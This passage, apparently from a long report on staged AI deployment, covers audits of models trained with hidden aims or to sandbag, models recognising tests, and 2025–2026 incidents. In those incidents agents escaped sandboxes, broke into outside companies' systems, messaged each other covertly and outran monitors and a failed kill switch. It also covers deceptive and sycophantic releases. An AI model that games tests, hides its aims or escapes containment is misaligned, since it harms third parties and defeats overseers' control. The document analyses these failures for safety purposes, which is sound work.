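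Outsiders can run a weaker version of this experiment. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the forecasts were right about which of two models behaved better about 64 per cent of the time. A regulator without access to company data would learn something from this, but not enough to overrule a developer with much confidence.

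### Audits of models with planted aims

A simulated release measures faults that show up in ordinary use. To test whether auditors can find a fault that is harder to detect, researchers need a model whose fault they already know, so they train one and don't tell the auditors what the fault is.

In the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted the scoring system used in its training would rate highly, even where this served users badly. They then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found this objective. The fourth team could only query the model and failed. Later that year, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an automated auditor had found 7 of 10 behaviours planted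 in test models.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment than one with four teams and a single model. It used 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess to it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. The investigator was told that there was something to find, and it succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right.

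Even on these generous terms, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which generated many varied prompts for the model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Tools for reading the model's internal workings helped less, so they may not soon make up for the limits of behavioural tests. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might well do better.

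Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours in two ways, and the average combines very different success rates for the two groups of models. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded about 85 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. For models that had learned from examples, the figure works out at only about 31 per cent. A developer worried about an accidental fault doesn't know which group the fault would resemble, so it can't use the benchmark figures as its own probability of detection.

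Different tools also helped find different behaviours. Transcripts from Petri, a program that puts a model through invented scenarios, slightly lowered the investigator's overall success. With the transcripts, the investigator found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but found a planted concern for animal welfare in 37, down from 60. This fits the earlier point that stages add more when they differ from one another.

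In January 2026 Anthropic tested the kind of audit it runs before its own releases. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced about 2,100 transcripts, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the sabotage correctly. But its overall report on the other two saboteurs omitted the sabotage, and their average scores looked normal. The human found these two by reading the worst transcripts.

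The dangerous behaviour had appeared, but the audit would still have missed it without a careful reader. The result is encouraging for detecting blatant faults. Treutlein and colleagues note, however, that they had not trained the saboteurs to conceal anything, and they name concealment as the next thing to test.

An audit by the UK's AI Security Institute gives some idea of how much harder that is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which had learned to understate their abilities in certain tests. The other three were harmless, but their makers had given them odd habits to confuse the auditors. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the two that understated their abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. With another 80 hours and permission to train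 the models, they classified two of the five correctly, fewer than they would get on average by tossing a coin for each model.

In the same experiment, training on a single correct example restored the full performance of every model that had been understating it. Taylor and colleagues found that this worked better for correcting the problem than for detecting it, because the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too. But a developer that only wants to know how capable a model is may not need to know whether it was holding back. The experiment involved few models, and people had deliberately trained them to fool auditors, so we can't infer from it how often auditors would miss a fault that arose by accident.

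Access also matters in the later audits. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors with only outside access missed a planted loyalty, and did only modestly better once they knew whom it favoured. False alarms are also common. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an automated auditor cleared a model with nothing planted in it in at most about half of its attempts.

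These numbers can go into the calculation from the previous section. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its model has a hidden aim. If an audit detects such an aim 58 per cent of the time and never flags a model without one, a pass lowers that chance to about 2.2 per cent. If the audit instead wrongly flags half of the models without a hidden aim, a pass lowers the chance only to about 4.2 per cent, because a model with a hidden aim is then almost as likely to pass as one without. The two rates come from different experiments, so the result is only an illustration, but it shows that false alarms make a pass less reassuring as well as wasting time.

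### How often models recognise a test

Every result so far is less informative if models behave differently in situations they classify as tests. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 records of its own behaviour and asked it whether each came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.4 per cent of real conversations as tests, and 5.1 per cent of simulated ones. For the conventional tests, which ranged from mathematics problems to checks for scheming, the figure was between 98.9 and 100 per cent.

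It mostly relied on obvious signs, such as a question laid out like an exam. It mistook some real conversations for tests for similar reasons, since some users test the model for fun or paste in their homework.

Being able to recognise a test when asked is different from considering the possibility unprompted. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that the model might be in an alignment test in 0.02 per cent of real conversations and 27 per cent of the scheming tests. Broader reasoning about how someone would grade or monitor the model, which OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12 per cent of real conversations and 62 per cent of the scheming tests.

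Other models are also good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) scored 12 of them on how often they rated a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. On some sets of tests, three leading closed models gave an average probability of more than 83 per cent that they were looking at a test.

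The system cards of recent models show the same trend. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that it seemed largely able to distinguish tests from real use internally, though this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. In one of OpenAI's main alignment tests, GPT-6 Astra never took a forbidden shortcut that its predecessor had taken most of the time. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs.

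Some evaluators no longer trust their own results. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5, because the model's responses so often included remarks that the scenarios were tests, according to the system card (quoted in Willison, 2025). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

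In the worst case, recognition distorts results so much that only the tests a model fails to recognise count as evidence. GPT-5.2 recognised all but about one of some 10,000 scheming tests.

Editing a model's reasoning to add or remove remarks about being tested has had inconsistent effects on its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments that did this. In one, the edits changed how often the model acted covertly. In another, on open models, they had at most a small effect on the answers. Models that mention a test often behave more safely in it, but system cards usually count only written mentions, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

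Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. OpenAI found that a model can correctly identify an alignment test but misjudge which behaviour will score well, for instance by deciding that it should obey a dangerous instruction. A bad result may therefore be as misleading as a good one.

Bostrom's argument about good behaviour in the box requires a system that recognises a test and behaves well because of it. These experiments establish fairly firmly that models recognise tests, but they are much weaker evidence about why models behave well in them. They also show the best feature of simulated deployment, which is that GPT-5.2 was no more suspicious of replayed conversations than of real ones. But the replayed conversations look real because they are ordinary, and no developer has real conversations to replay in which someone gave a model control over something important for the first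 time.

Tests can also become uninformative when a model cheats on them. When METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, the model exploited bugs in the tests or broke their rules more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

### Whether models look for safety evidence

Companies may hand some of the work at a gate to AI systems, which will have to decide whether to look for evidence of danger. Tafveez tested this in September 2026 with a benchmark called SAFE, described in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* In each of the benchmark's 900 scenarios, a model is about to deploy a system in medicine, fraud detection, cybersecurity, content moderation or drug discovery. The model can inspect the available safety evidence first or deploy at once.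 If it inspects the evidence, it finds a problem and chooses whether to halt, go ahead or fix part of the problem.

A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150 and a halt earned nothing. Tafveez varied how likely a problem was, how bad it would be, the penalty for looking and how directly the scenario pointed to the evidence. He ran every scenario five times on each of four models.

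Claude Opus 4.8 inspected the evidence 96 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 72 per cent, GPT-5.5 68 per cent and OpenAI's older model o3 48 per cent. The severity of the possible problem had the largest effect. o3 inspected the evidence in 15 per cent of cases when the problem was trivial and 89 per cent when it was serious. Failing to inspect the evidence was a bigger weakness than choosing wrongly afterwards, since models that found a problem calling for a halt made the right choice at least 88 per cent of the time.

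The models inspected less often when they lost points for it. In 50 scenarios that Tafveez selected for closer study, every model always inspected when doing so lost no points and had no other consequences. When inspecting lost them 60 points, the rate fell to 72 per cent for Opus, 33 per cent for GPT-5.5, 32 per cent for Sonnet and 18 per cent for o3. When inspecting lost no points but might lead to delay or cancellation, o3 inspected only 40 per cent of the time, while Opus and GPT-5.5 still always inspected.

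Some of this is defensible on the terms the models had. If an undiscovered problem always led to failure, inspecting and then halting where necessary would gain

150 × p − c

points on average, where p is the probability of a problem and c is the price of looking. At a price of 60, inspection pays only if p is above 40 per cent, so a model that skips a costly check for an unlikely problem may simply be maximising its score. But the same formula implies that probability should matter a lot, and it hardly did. Raising p from 10 to 70 per cent raised inspection by at most 21 percentage points for any model, although nearly all of them explained their choices as a weighing of expected gains and losses.

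Sonnet's explanations would also give a supervisor a poor idea of what would make it check. When Tafveez raised the probability in cases where Sonnet had skipped the check, Sonnet mentioned the change in more than 90 per cent of them but changed its decision in only 30 per cent.

The scenarios are artificial, and in each one the model is told that evidence may exist, what it costs and how likely a problem is. In real use, a model would often have to notice for itself that nobody had checked.

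## AI failures of 2025 and 2026, and the stage at which each was found

Between April 2025 and September 2026, AI companies disclosed enough failures to compare staged deployment in practice with staged deployment in experiments. For each failure, it helps to know which checks the system had passed, where the fault appeared, what the system could access at the time, how quickly people responded, and what they changed.

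### Stopped before release: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and planned an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the update. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not tell people about actions it had or hadn't taken.

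The release gate worked as intended. Internal tests found the fault before any customer had the model, and within four weeks of the previous release, OpenAI decided to give up the launch.

But tests could detect this fault, and a model whose deception testers can measure is much less worrying than one that deceives the testers too. Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its task and "avoiding laziness" when it meets an obstacle. Customers pay for an agent that keeps trying, so a developer can't simply train the model to be less persistent.

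OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November. OpenAI's rules require a safety review before each new stage, so GPT-6.2 should have passed one. Outsiders can't tell from this whether OpenAI removed the tendency to deceive or only brought the test scores down. The day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a fault does not necessarily fix the fault. He said developers need evidence that the improvement holds beyond those tests.

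### Found in limited internal use: a long-running model

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. OpenAI had built the model to work alone for very long periods. The model first went through the company's usual pre-deployment evaluations, which were designed for shorter tasks. A limited group of staff then began to use it under monitoring.

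During that use, the model had access to real working tasks and some of the company's computing systems, and it acted outside its permitted limits in ways the evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then restored it on a limited basis several weeks before publishing *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) on 20 July. It did not publish the length of the pause. One of the model's actions had a small effect outside the company. OpenAI reversed the action quickly, but outsiders had already seen the result and built on it. This caused no harm, but it is a mild example of an effect that rollback can't undo.

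OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks, gave users a better view of what it was doing, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The old controls checked one action at a time, so they could miss a series of individually acceptable actions that added up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low severity.

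OpenAI sees the episode as an example of staged deployment working. It argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a developer should start with limited access, watch closely and be ready to pull back. In this case, OpenAI found the gaps before it expanded access.

Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing and for publishing a candid account, but he drew a different conclusion. He thinks the underlying fault is that the model puts finishing the task above its instructions and what the user obviously wants. The new safeguards mostly catch the model's attempts to get around its limits, and do much less to reduce its inclination to try. He writes that iteration can work if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but that they are "sitting on a time bomb" if they use it to patch each visible symptom. He would expect a more capable model to find further ways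 around its limits after OpenAI had closed the known ones.

The replay doesn't settle this, because OpenAI tested the safeguards on the incidents it had built them to stop. Later events give Mowshowitz some support. Two months later, GPT-6.1 Astra also went beyond its instructions. OpenAI also named persistence at seemingly impossible tasks as one cause of a far more serious incident, which it was uncovering the same week it published its account of the long-running model. Still, OpenAI is right on the narrower point that limited use exposed a fault the tests had missed, and did so while the company could still withdraw the model.

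### Found after a break-in: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of how well AI can exploit security flaws, and they were looking for the answers. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The main check at this stage was on the sandbox, which OpenAI had tested and validated. The company had also switched off many of the protections that its customers' models run with, to measure what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and, in most cases, no contact with one another, but they gained both through weaknesses in a shared internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and reports by others give this sequence.

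- On 12 May, during training, an agent used the shared service to leave a note for other agents. This grew into an unofficial message board.
- In late May, agents reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this, but the people who later led the response did not grasp its significance.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call decided that the test need not stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).
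- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought the shared service down. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to communicate and get online.
- On 9 July, they broke into an application at another company, and on 11 July into Hugging Face, which cut them off on 13 July, as Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing which AI model was behind it, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).
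- On 19 July, a further alert led OpenAI to begin stopping the runs. It made the connection with Hugging Face the next day and went public on 21 July.

OpenAI halted the agents 68 days after the first warning sign and ten days after the first break-in at another company. Hugging Face stopped the attack on its own systems six days before OpenAI began to shut the agents down. By then, Axios reports, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring.

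The first of the five conditions for catching a danger in time was easily met. Signs of the danger appeared two months early, and some people saw them. But the tests continued because the people who saw the signs and those who could have halted the tests did not put the facts together, a problem that better tests of the model would not have fixed.

Monitoring might have caught the agents earlier. OpenAI already had systems that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That estimate benefits from hindsight, since OpenAI tuned its monitors to this sort of behaviour during the investigation, but it is plausible because the agents discussed their plans so openly.

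There were also warning signs in the training data. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the system's limits and unauthorised messages between agents had both become more common as the run went on. Training had sometimes rewarded the cheating. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

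In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. A clean record in public use is therefore poor evidence of how the same model will behave inside the laboratory without those protections.

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model and wrote clearer rules on who may stop a run. It also made monitoring compulsory for all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It began training models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI called the incident a warning shot, a harmful but survivable failure that could prompt people to act.

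### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin rereading the records of its own security tests two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet and found six in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. These six runs made up three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

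The failed check was again on the container. Anthropic's instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for public use. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

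Once Anthropic looked, it stopped all such tests on the first day, had identified all three incidents by the second, and notified the organisations on the fifth. But about three months had already passed since the earliest incident. The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything, so developers can't count on victims to raise the alarm as Hugging Face did.

Spot checks would probably have missed these runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the records at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of picking any of the six:

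1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 0.04.

They would have needed to read about 15,400 for a 50% chance. Anthropic said it would expand its continuous monitoring of test records and check its contractors more rigorously.

Anthropic regards these as operational failures more than alignment failures, because Claude had good reason to think that the targets were part of the exercise. It points out that its newest model stopped once it concluded that a target was real. But Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, and it never stopped the attack for that reason. Anthropic accepts that three uncontrolled incidents can't show that newer models behave better. Its distinction between operations and alignment is fair for the models that mistook real targets for part of the exercise, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well.

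Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet during a security test and broke into another organisation's system. Meta attributed the open connection to a configuration error by Irregular and was still investigating, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's containment, its ability to detect such behaviour as it happens, and its rules for reducing a model's safeguards during tests. Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May, in a test that Irregular also ran (Willison, 2026).

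He also links Irregular to incidents that OpenAI disclosed, so the same contractor was involved at four competing companies. Outside testing is meant to add an independent check, and it may well do so for the results. But if several companies rent the same test environment, the same kind of mistake can recur at all of them, just as several stages of one deployment can miss the same things.

### OpenAI's two pauses

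OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in the following months. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that its upcoming Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and it halted any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The pause was prompted by the Hugging Face incident and by the approach of Astra, which had played no part in that incident.

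Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The company's Preparedness Framework had already committed it to stopping at the threshold that triggered the pause. That rule influenced the company's actions, though it was written before anyone knew which model would trigger it or what the delay would cost. When OpenAI announced the pause, smaller runs had resumed under new controls, but its largest planned training run remained on hold.

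The second pause ran from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes, but the run continued for more than two hours. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed.

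Afterwards, OpenAI cut frontier training off from the internet altogether, as Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that when the company's strongest models attacked the new barriers, they found weaknesses including ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for agents on separate tasks to communicate. By November the company was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

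OpenAI's response in September, compared with July, is the best evidence here that a company can learn from a failure. The time from first sign to halt fell from 68 days to under three hours. The September agent reached a chatbot, while the July agents had reached another company's production servers. But an agent got past the new controls only about a month after they were introduced. OpenAI had become much faster at noticing and stopping this type of failure but could not yet prevent it. A response time of two and a half hours won't be enough if the next agent needs only an hour to do something irreversible.

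The pauses were voluntary and short. They show that a developer can halt its most valuable work for about two weeks, but how much they show about companies under pressure from rivals is a separate question.

### Found after general release

Two failures of 2025 involved far less capable systems, and neither required a model to break out of anything.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The update had passed the company's offline tests, and a small group of users who tried it in a live comparison liked it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and went ahead. The new version agreed with users too readily and praised poor ideas. It had little power to act in the world, but about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and later said it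 would treat such problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

The trial with users was misleading because people tend to like flattery, and a larger trial of the same design would have produced stronger evidence for releasing the update. The best evidence against the update came from the few people who vaguely sensed that something was wrong, but they had no numbers to counter the favorable ones. Rollback worked well because the model ran on OpenAI's own machines, although it could not take back advice the model had already given.

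In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. The model might respond correctly when someone first mentioned suicide, but give an answer that broke its rules many messages later. OpenAI published this on the day that the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company over his long conversations with the chatbot. OpenAI did not withdraw the model, but said it would strengthen the safeguards for long conversations and soon added parental controls.

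This fault should have been easier to anticipate than the others, because Microsoft's Bing chatbot had gone wrong in long conversations in early 2023. OpenAI's simulated releases of 2026 still tested only one reply per conversation.

### The cases side by side

The table lists the main cases. For incidents in testing and training, the fourth column shows what the system reached, which was more than its developer intended.

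| Case | Earlier checks | Where the failure appeared | What the system could reach | Time to respond | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed the internal safety tests | Internal testing | No customers | Stopped before release | OpenAI shelved the model |
| Long-running model, disclosed July 2026 | Tests designed for shorter tasks | Limited internal use | Staff tasks and some company systems | Length of pause unpublished | Monitoring of whole sessions |
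| OpenAI and Hugging Face, May–July 2026 | Validation of the sandbox | Training and security tests | Internet, OpenAI's and other firms' systems | 68 days from first sign, 10 from first outside break-in | Compulsory monitoring, clearer power to halt |
| Anthropic's three incidents, from April 2026 | Sandbox believed to be offline | Security tests | Internet and three organisations' systems | About three months for the earliest | Plans for more continuous monitoring of test records |
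| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, disclosed August 2026 | Sandbox believed to be offline | Security test | Internet and one organisation's system | Unknown | Meta opened an investigation |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | Controls adopted after July | Training | A public chatbot service | About two and a half hours | Frontier training taken offline |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Offline tests and a trial with users | General release | About 500 million weekly users | Three days | Behaviour problems can block a launch |
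| Long conversations, acknowledged August 2025 | Safeguards that worked better in short exchanges | General release | Users' time and trust | Unknown, with no withdrawal | Work on long conversations, parental controls |

Four of the eight failures began in training or testing, before the people responsible thought they had deployed anything. Those four include every case in which a model broke into another organisation. Staged deployment is supposed to limit a system's access until it has proved safe, but in these cases the least proven systems obtained the widest access, partly because their developers had removed safeguards to test them properly. A test of dangerous abilities gives a model both a reason and an opportunity to use them. Developers should therefore count the test as a stage, with its own resource grant.

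Only GPT-6.1 Astra had no known effect outside the company. In every other case, someone outside saw the effects, used the product or owned the computers involved. None of the known effects came close to a catastrophe. These cases are therefore decent evidence that staged deployment can find faults while they are still survivable, but little evidence that it finds them before they reach people outside the company.

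### The failures that nobody has found

This table contains only failures that someone detected and made public. Suppose it lists eight. The true total is about ten if developers and victims find and disclose 80 per cent of all failures, and about 100 if they find and disclose 8 per cent. The table would look the same in either case, so nobody can use it to work out what share of failures staged deployment catches.

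The number of known incidents depends heavily on whether anyone looks for them. On 22 July, Anthropic knew of no such incidents. By the end of 24 July, it knew of three, all of which had happened before 22 July, because it had searched security tests in which Claude might have had internet access. A similar search of other kinds of work might or might not find more.

The faults that are found also tend to be conspicuous. The Hugging Face agents crashed a shared service and wrote out their plans in plain words. Mowshowitz observes that models have mostly escaped their limits to finish a task and then reported finishing it, and that if any escaped for other reasons, we might not know. The table would not include a model that hid its misbehaviour well, which is the kind people most need to find.

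Companies also choose what to disclose. An attack on someone else's servers is hard to keep quiet, but a company can drop a bad model before release and never mention it. That would make staging look less effective than it is, because some of its successes would go unreported. OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Companies may also say less for fear of appearing to boast. Mowshowitz says OpenAI kept its description of the long-running model off its official social media account because it worried people would take it for hype.

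The table also omits incidents that would make the companies look worse. Kobie lists further incidents that OpenAI has admitted, in which its agents breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites and leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the Australian breach. The table draws heavily on OpenAI, which has published more detail than its rivals. That could mean that it has more failures or just that it is more open about them.

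Outside investigators can correct some of this. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three people worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days, and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But OpenAI chose the period that counted as the incident, 7 to 13 July, according to Redwood's post on the investigation (Greenblatt, 2026). The first message between agents dates from 12 May.

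METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies in its *Frontier Risk Report*. After OpenAI's disclosure in July, METR urged the companies to log such incidents systematically and submit the worst to independent investigation, The Decoder reports. A full log would help with failures that companies know about but don't publish. For failures that nobody has noticed, a company would have to measure how likely it is to detect them. A separate team could stage harmless violations without warning, much as researchers test auditors with planted faults, and record how many the company's monitors flag, how many its staff recognise and how long they take to stop the run. The results would cover only the kinds of misbehaviour the team had thought of, but they would test whether noticing a violation leads staff to stop the run, the step that failed in OpenAI's response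 in June.

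## Staged rollouts in medicine, aviation, software and driverless cars

A list of known AI failures can't show what share of failures staged deployment catches, because nobody knows how many failures the list leaves out. Older industries have better records. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a record of every drug it has approved, so researchers can count years later how many had a danger that the trials missed.

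### Drugs

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials in people. In phase 1, researchers give small and then larger doses to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to learn what dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, they give the drug to perhaps a few hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and what side effects it has. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. The FDA has traditionally expected at least two well-controlled trials before approval, though *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* describes a shift over the past decade towards evidence that companies collect afterwards.

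Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter phase 1 never reach the market, so staged trials do screen out many drugs. But most of the trials used to support an approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. A new safety risk later led to a warning or a withdrawal for 32 per cent of them. The first of these events came a median of about four years after approval.

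Most of these safety events were fairly modest, so the one-third figure overstates how often the trials fail. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, counts 61 boxed warnings (the FDA's most serious kind of label warning), 59 public safety communications and three withdrawals among the 123 events. Only about one drug in 74 proved too dangerous to sell. Doctors kept prescribing the others and knew more about the risks.

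Some dangers take much longer to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an earlier study that put a drug's chance of a new boxed warning or withdrawal at 20 per cent over 25 years. Half of the new boxed warnings took more than seven years.

Faster approval may miss more safety problems, though the evidence is mixed. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs with accelerated approval, which can rest on fewer and shorter trials. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, at a median of 2.2 years, but that count includes ordinary additions to the label. At most 12 of the 52 drugs (23 per cent) had a boxed warning, safety communication or withdrawal, the only events Downing and colleagues counted.

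Studies done after a drug is approved don't always find anything new. *Analysis of Mandatory Post‐Marketing Surveillance Studies Supports Revised Regulatory Requirements in Korea* covers 24 such studies. Of these, 22 measured how well a drug worked in ordinary use, and none of their results differed significantly from those of the original trials. This is some reassurance about the trials, but none of the 24 studies had a comparison group, so they could easily have missed a drug that slightly increased the rate of a common illness.

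Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 as easier on the stomach than rival drugs. In 2000, a trial called VIGOR, with about 8,000 arthritis patients, found heart attacks in 0.4 per cent of those who took Vioxx and 0.1 per cent of those who took an older drug, naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The trial couldn't rule this out because nobody in it took a placebo.

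A second trial, APPROVe, settled the question in September 2004. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel by comparing it with a placebo in about 2,600 people over three years. Those on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at a rate of 1.5 per 100 patients a year, against 0.78 on placebo, and the difference became apparent only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug that month, after some 80 million people had taken it.

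A typical trial before approval had almost no chance of finding this. With 500 patients on each side for six months, and even if the extra risk began on the first day, researchers should expect

250 × 0.015 ≈ 3.8 events on Vioxx and 250 × 0.0078 ≈ 2 on placebo.

Chance alone often produces a gap of that size. Yet the same difference in rates means about 7,200 extra events a year for every million people taking the drug.

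The rule of three for clean records assumes that people recognise a failure when they see one. Heart attacks are common, so no individual doctor could tell that Vioxx had caused one. Similarly, if a coding assistant occasionally planted a security flaw, the flaw would look like an ordinary bug, and a developer might need to compare the assistant's code with code from another source to notice that it had too many flaws.

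Size and length were only part of the problem. VIGOR had produced a real warning four years earlier, but the company selling the drug was also the one interpreting it.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed the plane was flying at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing hadn't told pilots that the software existed.

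In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, as JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) recounts. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS. The crash was a warning, and the FAA quickly understood much of it. Eight days later, it issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond when an aircraft's trim pushes the nose down by itself. By then, it had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design.

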